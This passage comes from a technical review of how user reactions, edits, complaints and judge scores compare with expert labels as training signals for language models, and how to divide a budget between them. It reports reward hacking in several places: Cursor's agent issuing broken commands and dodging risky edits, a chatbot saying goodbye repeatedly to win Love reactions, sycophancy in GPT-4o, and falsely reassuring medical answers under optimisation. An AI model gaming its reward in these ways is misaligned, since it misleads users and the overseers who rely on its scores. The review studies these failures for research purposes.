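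When people differ, a developer also has to decide whose preferences to spend the budget on. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who Should We Listen to More?* using written profiles of imaginary people. A small model predicted each person's choices, and the method replaced 20% of those predictions with true labels.

To choose which ones, the method compares the small model's prediction, p, with the average prediction of three stronger models, q. It estimates the small model's error as

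q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²

If the small model gives a response a 90% chance and the stronger models give it 30%, the estimated error is 0.57. If the small model gives it 50%, the estimate is 0.25 regardless of the stronger models' predictions. The method can therefore find cases where the small model is confident but wrong. It then gives extra weight to people whose preferences the small model predicts poorly and to any group the developer wants to prioritise.

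Ding and colleagues compared the resulting models with one trained only on AI predictions and one trained only on true labels. With 20% true labels, their method closed 75–86% of the gap between these two models in predicting people's preferences. Another active method closed 50–59%, and uncertainty sampling 40–49%. In absolute terms, the lead over the other active method was small, at 0.3 to 0.5 points on a 100-point scale. The true labels were synthetic, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with real people's answers.

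In a small test, 13 people ranked the models by how well their written responses suited the profiles. The models with 20% and 100% true labels had nearly the same average rank (2.30 and 2.31), but the 100% model came first more often, in 38% of cases compared with 27%.

Ding and colleagues also tried doubling the weight on a randomly chosen tenth of the people, without giving extra weight to those the model predicted poorly. That tenth received over a third of the labels, and their preferences became much better represented in the training data, but average representation across everyone fell.

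Developers can also ask people to give the correct answer instead of choosing the better of two AI answers. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a budget between these two kinds of request, using a method that learns the division from the data. This matters for the medicines assistant because a pharmacist who writes down the correct dose provides information that no number of comparisons between two wrong doses can supply.

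## What users' behaviour is worth as a training signal

Raters who compare responses know that they are labelling, but most chatbot users never label anything. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Search engines learn from clicks, but chatbot users rarely click on links. They do copy answers, edit them, complain about them in the next message and move the mouse while reading. To train on this behaviour, a developer has to turn each action into a label, which requires an assumption about why the user did it.

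### Behaviour as a noisy choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every such act as a choice among alternatives, made by someone who tends to pick the better ones. The chance that the person picks option c is

P(c) = e^(β × reward of c) / (sum of e^(β × reward) over all the options)

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, the choice is random and carries no information. With two options and a β of 1, the choice model is the Bradley–Terry model.

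The alternatives are often implicit. Someone who switches off a robot could have let it carry on, so the robot can compare two futures, one in which it stops now and one in which it finishes what it was doing. It should conclude that the person prefers the first. A chatbot developer can read users' behaviour in the same way:

| Behaviour | Assumed alternative | Resulting label | How the label can be wrong |
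|---|---|---|---|
| Copying an answer | Not copying it | The answer was good | The user copied it to show a friend the mistake |
| Editing a draft | Leaving it alone | The new version is better | The user added facts the model could not have known |
| Complaining | Moving on | The response was bad | The user forgot to mention a requirement |
| Reading one response for longer | Reading the other | The user preferred the first | The first was harder to understand |

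If the expert and the user want the same thing and we know β for each, we can calculate an exchange rate between their choices. When two responses are close in quality, the information in one choice is proportional to β², so an expert comparison with a β of 1 is worth 25 user choices with a β of 0.2.

Users' behaviour gives a biased training signal if the developer is wrong about which alternatives they were choosing from. Suppose a nurse corrects the dose in a clumsy draft but has no time to improve the prose. If the developer assumes that the nurse chose from all possible texts, the model learns that clumsy prose is ideal, rather than only that the corrected version is better than the draft. Jeon and colleagues warn about this risk when the options are implicit.

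### Silence and self-selection

Copying has two problems that most passive signals share. Users can be satisfied with an answer without copying it, so not copying doesn't imply disapproval. They also copy some kinds of answer much more often than others. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with a chatbot's factual answers and 80% are satisfied with its casual replies. If satisfied users copy half of the factual answers but only 5% of the casual replies, the copy rates are 40% and 4%. A reward model that treats uncopied responses as bad will estimate that factual answers are ten times as likely to be good.

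A developer who knew the two reaction rates could divide by them and get 80% in both cases. But low reaction rates make the logs much less informative. For estimating the share of satisfied users, one honest verdict is as informative as 6 logged factual answers or 96 logged casual replies. The correction is also sensitive to errors in the rates. If the developer thinks the 5% reaction rate is 6%, the estimate falls from 80% to 67%.

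Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to learn the reaction rates from the logs themselves. They sort responses into four groups, according to whether the user was satisfied and whether the user was inclined to react. Copying reveals only the satisfied users who react, and the other three groups all look like silence. One small network predicts p, the chance that the user was satisfied, and another predicts a, the chance that the user was inclined to react. If the user didn't copy the response, the chance that it was good is

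p(1 − a) / (1 − pa)

Suppose p, the initial chance that the answer is good, is 80%. If users nearly always copy good answers of this kind (a = 90%) and this one isn't copied, the chance that it was good falls to 29%. If they rarely copy them (a = 5%), the chance falls only to 79%. Both networks train on these probabilities, update their predictions and repeat.

The logs can't fully separate the two quantities, though, because the copy rate measures only their product. A 4% copy rate could mean 80% satisfaction and a 5% reaction rate, or 5% satisfaction and an 80% reaction rate. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if it estimates the group probabilities correctly, but estimating them is the hard part. The training rules for the two networks are also symmetric, so they don't determine which network learns satisfaction and which learns the inclination to react. Asking a random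 sample of users whether they were satisfied would help distinguish the two.

They tested the method on three data sets with complete ratings, hiding some of the ratings to imitate user behaviour. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true ratings that each reward model explained:

| Data set | Silence treated as disapproval | Best earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
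| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Earlier methods that allow for satisfied but silent users already achieved most of the improvement. Correcting for silence matters most when few satisfied users react. On UltraFeedback, the new method beat treating silence as disapproval by about 0.65 when 10% of satisfied users reacted, and by 0.10 when 90% did.

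However, the simulated users' chance of reacting depended on whether the response was good, not on the kind of question. The experiment therefore didn't test the method where users react at different rates to different kinds of response, such as factual answers and casual conversation.

### Edits as demonstrations or preferences

An edit is more informative than a click because it shows what the user wanted instead. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to use edits. The developer can train the model to write the edited text, treat the edit as a preference for the new version over the old, or train the model to reduce the amount of editing users do.

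The best way to train on users' edits depends partly on how thorough the users are. Suppose a user turns any draft into the ideal version at least 30% of the time. If the developer treats the edits as demonstrations, up to 70% of the original gap between the model and the ideal could remain under the paper's guarantee, however many edits there are. This is another limit on what biased data can achieve. Under the paper's assumptions, treating edits as preferences avoids this limit, because an edit only has to improve the draft. But the edits then have to cover the kinds of response that the trained model will write.

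Misra and colleagues tested this with language models acting as users who had hidden preferences, such as a liking for bullet points. Thorough users edited for all their preferences and partial users for a random few. A small model trained on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails. The table shows how much a thorough user then had to change, relative to the length of the model's text (lower is better):

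| Use of the edits | Summaries, thorough editors | Summaries, partial editors | Emails, thorough editors | Emails, partial editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

For summaries, demonstrations from partial editors were almost useless, as the theory predicts. The same edits were very useful when the model learned from them in both ways at once, though this combination helped little when partial editors worked on emails. The number of edits that equal an expert label must therefore depend heavily on the training method. The researchers also tried keeping all the trained models and gradually favouring whichever one's outputs needed the least editing on new requests. This was never the best option in the table, but it avoided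 the worst failures.

Of the passive signals, edits by professionals at work come closest to expert labels. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected such edits in *Echo* from programmers using a code-completion tool at Tencent Cloud. When the tool suggests code, it records the text before and after the cursor. Once the programmer moves on, whatever is now between those two passages is treated as the right answer, whether the programmer accepted, changed or ignored the suggestion. Language models then trim this code to the part the tool should have suggested and discard inconsistent examples.

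The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months of training on such examples and improving the pipeline. Among users outside the company, it was 25.0% with the old model and 37.6% with the new one. The new model had also learned when to suggest nothing, which can raise the acceptance rate without improving any suggestion. But the share of code written by AI also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside the company, so the suggestions probably did improve.

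In a separate test on Python, scores generally kept rising as the training set grew from 30,000 to 200,000 examples. These results measure what programmers kept, which an expert reviewer might not approve. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the final code is sometimes a quick workaround.

### Complaints in the next message

Users who don't edit a response often say what is wrong with it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort negative follow-ups into four types: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for missing information. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations and found that more than half of the later ones contained feedback.

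Detecting feedback automatically was much harder. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Praise was rare and could be misleading, because some users praised the model for complying with harmful requests.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints help in training. GPT-4o-mini wrote new responses to 20,000 requests whose original answers had drawn complaints, either with or without seeing the complaint. As a control, it also answered 20,000 random requests. Two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, trained on the new responses. The short questions came from MT-Bench and the complex ones from WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users:

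| Training responses | Vicuna, short | Vicuna, complex | Mistral, short | Mistral, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers, complaint shown | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating GPT-4o-mini, since random requests produced most of it too. Showing the complaints helped on short questions but gave worse results than random requests on complex ones. On complex questions, the complaints had negative value, so they have no exchange rate with expert labels.

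One of the researchers' explanations is that complex requests usually spell out what the user wants. If someone asks for a chart and then for a label on the y-axis, training the model to include the label from the start teaches it to guess at unstated wishes, which can make it follow detailed instructions less closely. The table shows results for requests from WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. With requests from another collection, showing the complaints also lowered both models' scores on complex questions.

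*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used complaints differently and had more success. GPT-4 had labelled almost 89,000 WildChat conversations, finding dissatisfaction in 12% and satisfaction in 5%. For each response that drew a complaint, the model being trained wrote a replacement. The researchers assumed that the replacement was better and trained the model on the pair with DPO.

Training with about 4,000 complaints raised a 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.1 and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 55.1 to 58.4. With 11,000 complaints, the best scores were 51.7 and 58.3. If those small differences are typical, additional complaints were already worth much less by 4,000.

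The main experiments in *DRIFT* have no control like Liu and colleagues' random requests. The rejected responses came from older versions of ChatGPT, so a newer model might improve simply by learning to prefer its own responses to the older ones. Pairing the newer model's responses with randomly chosen ChatGPT responses would show how much the complaints contributed.

### A signal for every word

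The methods above use a complaint to reject or rewrite a whole response. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use it to adjust individual tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model processes a logged response twice, once with the conversation up to that point and once with the user's next message added. The signal for each token is

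ln(probability with the next message / probability without it)

Suppose an email draft begins with "Hey", and the user asks for a formal tone. If the probability of "Hey" falls from 20% to 2%, the signal is −2.3, and training makes the word less likely in similar emails. If the user asks an unrelated question instead, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing. The developer doesn't have to decide which messages are complaints, but the model must be able to use the complaints to revise its answer.

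The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that a filter had selected for feedback, and separately on 14,000 random ones:

| Test | Before training | Filtered conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat responses (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Mathematics and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
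| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Training on filtered conversations gave better results than training on random ones on every test, though most of the differences were small. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on chat responses, from 37.9 to 46.1, but got slightly worse at mathematics and coding.

The same method adapted much faster to one person's taste. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions. The follow-ups came from the best possible judge, because the standard was the user's own taste. Follow-ups about whether medical advice is safe would not have that advantage.

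### Mouse movements and gaze

Chang and colleagues measured signals that users send unintentionally. They recruited 59 crowd workers, who asked chatbots 1,336 multi-turn questions about topics of their choice. About ten times a second, the website recorded the position of the mouse and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking. The workers also rated the responses, and in 695 cases they chose between two shown side by side.

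Reward models given only the text predicted these choices correctly about 55% of the time. A simple model that also used features such as reading time and the furthest point reached was right 64% of the time. Mouse data alone gave 63% and gaze data alone 61%. Mouse data was most informative for long responses, which users had to scroll through.

The 64% accuracy is probably too high, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the choices they later tested on. Without that step, accuracy was 61%. If the remaining errors were pure noise, the balanced-class formula would imply that about 22 traces equal one stated preference at 61% accuracy, or 12 at 64%. These rates compare traces with the user's stated choices, not with expert labels. Training the model to predict choices from traces also required several hundred stated choices.

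The researchers then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences. Predictions based on mouse data and text raised the average quality score by 0.35 points out of ten, compared with 0.12 for text alone and 0.11 for the workers' own stated choices. The predictions thus appeared to be worth more than the choices they were meant to predict, but the two were used with different training methods. The method used for the predictions gave more weight to confident ones, and the stated choices had no confidence levels. Adding gaze data made the predictions slightly more accurate but reduced the gain to 0.19, so a reward model's accuracy was again a poor guide to its value in training.

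### The experiment that would give an exchange rate

None of these studies has learning curves for both behaviour and expert labels:

| Study | Closest comparison | Missing for an exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, copying | Different shares of satisfied users reacting | Real users, and a curve for complete expert ratings |
| Misra and colleagues, edits | Thorough and partial editors | Real users, expert labels and several amounts of data |
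| Dong and colleagues, code | A model trained on ordinary human data | A curve for expert-written or expert-checked code |
| Liu and colleagues, complaints | Random requests | Expert labels and several amounts of data |
| *DRIFT*, complaints | 4,000 and 11,000 complaints | Expert labels on the same conversations |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, follow-ups | Filtered and random conversations | Expert labels and several amounts of data |
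| Chang and colleagues, mouse and gaze | Users' stated choices | Expert labels, and the same training method for both signals |

A developer could produce the missing curves by first sampling conversations at random, including those in which the user didn't react. Experts would label some for testing and others for training. The developer would train copies of one model on, say, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 expert-labelled conversations, and fresh copies on 10,000, 100,000 and a million conversations labelled only by behaviour. Both sets of labels would need the same form, such as "good" or "bad", and the same training method. The horizontal gap between the curves would give the exchange rate at each level of quality, and repeated runs would show how uncertain that rate is. Training on mixtures of the two kinds of label would give the marginal rate.

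A third curve should use the behaviour labels shuffled across conversations. Any improvement that remains comes from the conversations or the training method, as most of Mistral's improvement did, rather than from what users did.

The developer should also report the number of conversations before filtering. The filtered collection that Kleine Buening and colleagues used keeps about 3% of WildChat, so if ten filtered conversations equalled one expert label, the rate would be about 330 raw conversations per label.

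For the medicines assistant, the expert curve would be the hard part to measure. With 300 checks a month, the company would find only about six dangerous answers, too few for even one reliable point on the curve. It could save up checks for several months, or first measure the exchange rate for a more common fault, such as leaving out how often to take a medicine. But users may notice a missing instruction far more easily than a dangerous one, so the company could not assume that the exchange rate for one applies to the other.

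## What happens to the rate when a model is trained to please the cheap signal

Even a carefully measured exchange rate describes conversations from one particular model, and training that model on the cheap signal changes the conversations it produces. High-scoring responses become more common, including those that score well only because the signal overrates them. These overrated responses may be too rare in the original data to affect the measured rate, but they may make up most of what the trained model writes.

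Suppose the medicines assistant gives three kinds of answer, which users and pharmacists score out of ten:

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Users' score | Pharmacists' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 80% | 4 | 4 |
| Careful | 19% | 7 | 8 |
| Falsely reassuring | 1% | 9 | 0 |

Across random answers, the two scores have a correlation of 0.79, so users look like good judges. A pilot with 300 pharmacist checks would include only about three falsely reassuring answers. Now the company has the assistant write several answers to each question and keeps the one that users would score highest. This is *best-of-n sampling*, the simplest way to optimise a score:

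| Answers per question | Share of chosen answers that are falsely reassuring | Users' average score | Pharmacists' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 4% | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 11 | 10% | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 63% | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| 400 | 98% | 9.0 | 0.1 |

At first both scores rise, because the selection mostly replaces vague answers with careful ones. After that, only falsely reassuring answers can raise the users' score further. Collecting more reactions wouldn't help, since the example already assumes the company knows the users' scores exactly.

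Some errors do no harm when a model is trained on the cheap signal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant offset is one of these, because it leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged. In the medicines example, users also underrate careful answers by a point, and that does no harm either. The harm comes from an error that favours a kind of answer the model can produce more often.

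### Scaling laws for over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

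They measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence*, which captures how far the model's responses have moved from the starting model's. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.64 nats for 4 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score is

best-of-n sampling: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β ln d)

Here α describes how much early optimisation helps, and β how quickly the reward model's errors offset that benefit. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question. At d = 5 the gain falls back to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

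Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the reward model's errors on responses unlike those it learned from. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Random noise can't explain the decline. If noise and true quality are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, each point gained on the cheap score brings half a point of true quality, so true quality keeps rising.

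More preference labels raised the peak and reduced the over-optimisation. But below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many new comparisons helped substantially, whereas training on the same comparisons four times gave no improvement.

These reward models learned from the gold model's error-free labels, and optimising against them still went wrong. Labels from users would also carry the users' own bias.

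### What later work changed

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

A developer gains nothing from optimising harder with few comparisons, or from collecting more comparisons while optimising only lightly. The amount of optimisation, K, should grow in step with ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats of optimisation.

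In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97–99% of the variation in peak gain. When random noise changed a third of the labels, it still explained about 95%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the square-root form. The gold standard was again a reward model.

When the gain grows slowly with the number of labels, a small shortfall in the cheap signal can greatly change the exchange rate. Suppose the gain is proportional to √(ln M), where M is the number of labels, and a cheap signal always delivers 90% of the gain from the same number of expert labels. Matching 1,000 expert labels then takes about 5,000 cheap ones, or 5 per expert label, while matching 100,000 takes about 1.5 million, or 15 per expert label.

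Methods that train without a separate reward model, such as DPO, don't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the standard and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods.

Collecting fresh labels on the latest model's responses helps. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, should add βd ln k to the gain. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds with small models. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but most methods improved little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training the reward model on labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest round's labels.

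### A cheap judge against a stronger one

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a test similar to the medicines example. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini scoring each response against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much, both graded the model's answers to a separate set of hard health questions.

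Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. After the peak, training on more cheap scores made the model worse, so they were not worth buying at any price ratio.

The stronger judge is also an AI and may be biased, but a fixed bias in either judge would only shift that judge's scores up or down. It couldn't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by ignoring a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, which makes any one shortcut less reliable. With half the criteria ignored, scores late in training were 30.1% instead of 28.2% on health and 57.4% instead of 50.4% on science.

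### Thumbs-up and continued use in CharacterFlywheel

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main training reward came from a reward model fitted to the preferences of trained annotators. The team also trained models to predict user actions, such as pressing thumbs-up or replying within ten minutes.

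In a small study, the predictions of thumbs-up and continued use closely tracked the annotators' reward model. Both gave similar win rates between versions, and both rose over successive versions. A developer might conclude that these free signals could replace the annotators. Nie and colleagues instead judged them unsuitable for direct optimisation, because they found four biases:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the assistant asks a clarifying question and press it for the final answer, so the prediction favours long answers over questions.
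- Users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and goodbyes are common, so the prediction rewards flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. The prediction can therefore score well by recognising the type of conversation and ignoring the quality of the response.
- Satisfaction with earlier messages influences the score for the latest one.

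The team also cites the failure of version 12. On prompts from users, the reward model gave it a win rate of 70.7% against the previous version, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, its win rate was only 43.7%. In a live test, active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%.

Thumbs-up and continued use still help rank candidate responses. The system writes several responses to a prompt, and the highest-scoring ones become training examples if they pass a threshold. This optimises for the signal much more weakly than reinforcement learning does, because it only selects among responses that existing models write.

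Engagement was the measure of success throughout, so the four biases made these signals poor training targets even for keeping users talking. Users' reactions presumably track that goal much more closely than they would track a pharmacist's verdict.

### OpenAI's account of the sycophancy update

The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 had the same weakness on a larger scale. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it believes this reward and the update's other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable responses, so it probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term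 feedback".

OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial separately, so the episode doesn't show how much harm the thumbs data did alone.

The pre-release checks failed partly because they relied on the signal training had optimised. The live tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and usage, all of which a flattering model can improve. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It has since promised to add one and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when live tests look good.

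### User signals that developers have optimised successfully

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, got better results at Meta by giving user reactions a limited weight. They trained a reward model to predict "Love" reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live tests. They then trained three models with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on Love:

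| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a Love reaction, and the model with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. Safety scores also fell slightly in both models. Han and colleagues prefer the lower weight, although the 95% interval for its increase in Love reactions runs from about 1% to 19%. They suggest that rewarding Love only when the helpfulness score is already high would be a better safeguard.

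Coding tools have a more useful signal, because a programmer who accepts a suggestion usually wants that code. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the reward for Cursor's Tab model with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The expected reward is positive only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%, so the model learns to show nothing when the chance is lower. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together, these figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, so most of the benefit was fewer interruptions.

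Training Cursor's coding agent on user responses made its edits 2.3% more likely to stay in the code and reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.1%. But Jackson and colleagues found the agent exploiting the reward in two ways. The system discarded examples with broken commands, so the agent learned to issue a broken command when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The team found the second problem by monitoring how often the agent edited code, and then changed the reward.

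When users can't see a fault before they click, a separate check can catch it. In *What to Edit Next*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model in Alibaba's Qwen App to suggest further edits to a user's image. Training on clicks raised the share of suggestions that didn't fit the image, such as changing an object that wasn't there, from 3.0% to 3.7%. Adding an AI check of the image to the reward cut the share to 0.9%. In a live test, the final system got 32.7% more clicks per suggestion shown than the hand-prompted system it replaced.

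### Which uses keep a rate valid, and for how long

A measured rate is most reliable when the developer uses the signal to rank finished models that weren't trained on it. The correlation of 0.95 for Love reactions came from such models. Among the three models trained with different Love weights, ranking by the same score would put the least helpful one first. Choosing among a few responses from one model is also fairly safe, as with the four answers per question in the medicines example. But if the developer trains the next version on the chosen responses, the effect of selecting for the signal can build up over many versions.

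Alerts are safer than rewards because experts use them only to decide what to check. If users complain about a correct answer, the pharmacist wastes time checking it, but the model doesn't learn to avoid such answers. The rate can still drift as the model and its users change. In CharacterFlywheel, a reward model trained on labels up to September 2024 was right on 72.5% of that month's comparisons from logged conversations, but on only 57.2% of October's. Developers should therefore re-measure the rate at every release, and even a month may be too long to wait between measurements.

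When the signal is a training target, the schedule of checks should depend on how far the model has moved. The decline can begin almost immediately. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while its training reward rose. Checks at Yang and colleagues' interval of 20 steps would have caught the drop long before a check at the end of training.

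If the fault has become common, frequent checks can each cover only a few answers. In the medicines example, with 100 answers per question, checking five of the chosen answers would have a 99% chance of including a falsely reassuring one. With 11 answers per question, just before the pharmacists' score starts to fall, checking 22 would have a 91% chance. The pharmacists have to check the optimised model's current answers, because the original 300 random answers contained almost no falsely reassuring ones.

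Rarer faults are harder to catch. If training doubled the share of dangerous answers from 2% to 4%, comparing 300 checks from before training with 300 from after would usually miss the increase. A company with that budget can't re-measure often enough to train safely on user reactions, so it should use those reactions to choose which answers the pharmacists check and leave them out of the reward.

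## Dividing a budget between cheap signals and expert labels

A company that uses cheap scores only to measure its model still has to decide how many to buy, because money spent on a judge model can't be spent on experts. A short calculation gives the best split for the corrected average described earlier (the judge's average minus its average error on expert-checked items).

Suppose the company buys N judge scores at a price of c each and n expert labels at a price of C each. Let S be the variance of the judge's scores and D the variance of its errors. The estimate then has a variance of S/N + D/n. One more score lowers the first term by about S/N², so a dollar spent on scores lowers the variance by S/(cN²). A dollar spent on experts lowers it by D/(Cn²). If one of these is larger, the company should move money there. At the best split they are equal, which gives

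n/N = √(cD / (CS))

For example, take a judge that disagrees with the experts on 9% of items, half the time scoring too high and half the time too low. Its errors have a variance of 0.09. Its yes-or-no scores are evenly split, so their variance is 0.25. An expert label costs 100 times as much as a score, and the budget is 10,000 times the price of a score. The ratio is √(0.09/25), or 0.06, so the company should buy about 1,430 scores and 86 expert labels. The variance is then 0.001225, the same as with about 204 expert labels. Without the judge, the money would buy 100. (This ignores the cost of having the judge score the 86 expert-checked items, which is under 1% of the budget.)

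The 1,430 scores are equivalent to 118 expert labels, an average of 12 scores per label. But at the margin, replacing one label takes 100 scores, which equals the price ratio, as it does at any best split of the budget.

The table shows the best split at other price ratios, with a budget that always equals the price of 100 expert labels:

| Price ratio | Cheap scores | Expert labels | Equivalent expert labels |
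|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 345 | 65 | 119 |
| 100 | 1,430 | 86 | 204 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 95 | 251 |
| 10,000 | 16,400 | 98 | 269 |

As scores get cheaper, more of the money should go to experts, because a small sum buys all the scores the company can use and the remaining uncertainty comes from the judge's errors. Even free scores would only raise the total to 278. If the price ratio is below 6.25, this method does worse than spending everything on experts.

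### When a judge is worth paying for

The medicines assistant's judge needs the weighted correction, because its errors vary more than the pharmacists' labels do. If the expert-checked items are among those the judge scores, and ρ is the correlation between the scores and the labels, the rule becomes

n/N = √(c(1 − ρ²) / (Cρ²))

For that judge, ρ² is about 0.18. If a pharmacist's check costs 2,000 times as much as a score, the company should buy about 21 scores per check. Giving up three of its 300 checks would pay for about 6,250 scores and make the estimate as precise as one from 359 checks alone. Buying 30,000 scores would leave money for 285 checks and make the estimate as precise as one from 347 checks alone.

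With the best split of the budget, a judge saves money only if ρ² is above 4R/(R + 1)², where R is the expert's price divided by the judge's. The threshold is 0.04 when experts cost 100 times as much as the judge, 0.33 when they cost ten times as much and 0.64 when they cost four times as much. A weak judge can therefore save money if it is cheap enough, though the saving may be tiny.

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) derive a similar square-root rule for a different correction, which uses expert labels only to estimate how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers. They tested 56 pairings of a judge and a model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Only six needed fewer human labels than checking answers directly, and none did on a test that includes images. In those six, the judge saved money only if a human label cost more than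 a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 depending on the pairing.

These results probably understate how well the weighted correction would do, since it also uses the expert labels as direct evidence of the model's accuracy. But they confirm that agreement is a poor predictor of how many human labels a model will save. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it this way would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly.

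### A 5% expert share for ranking

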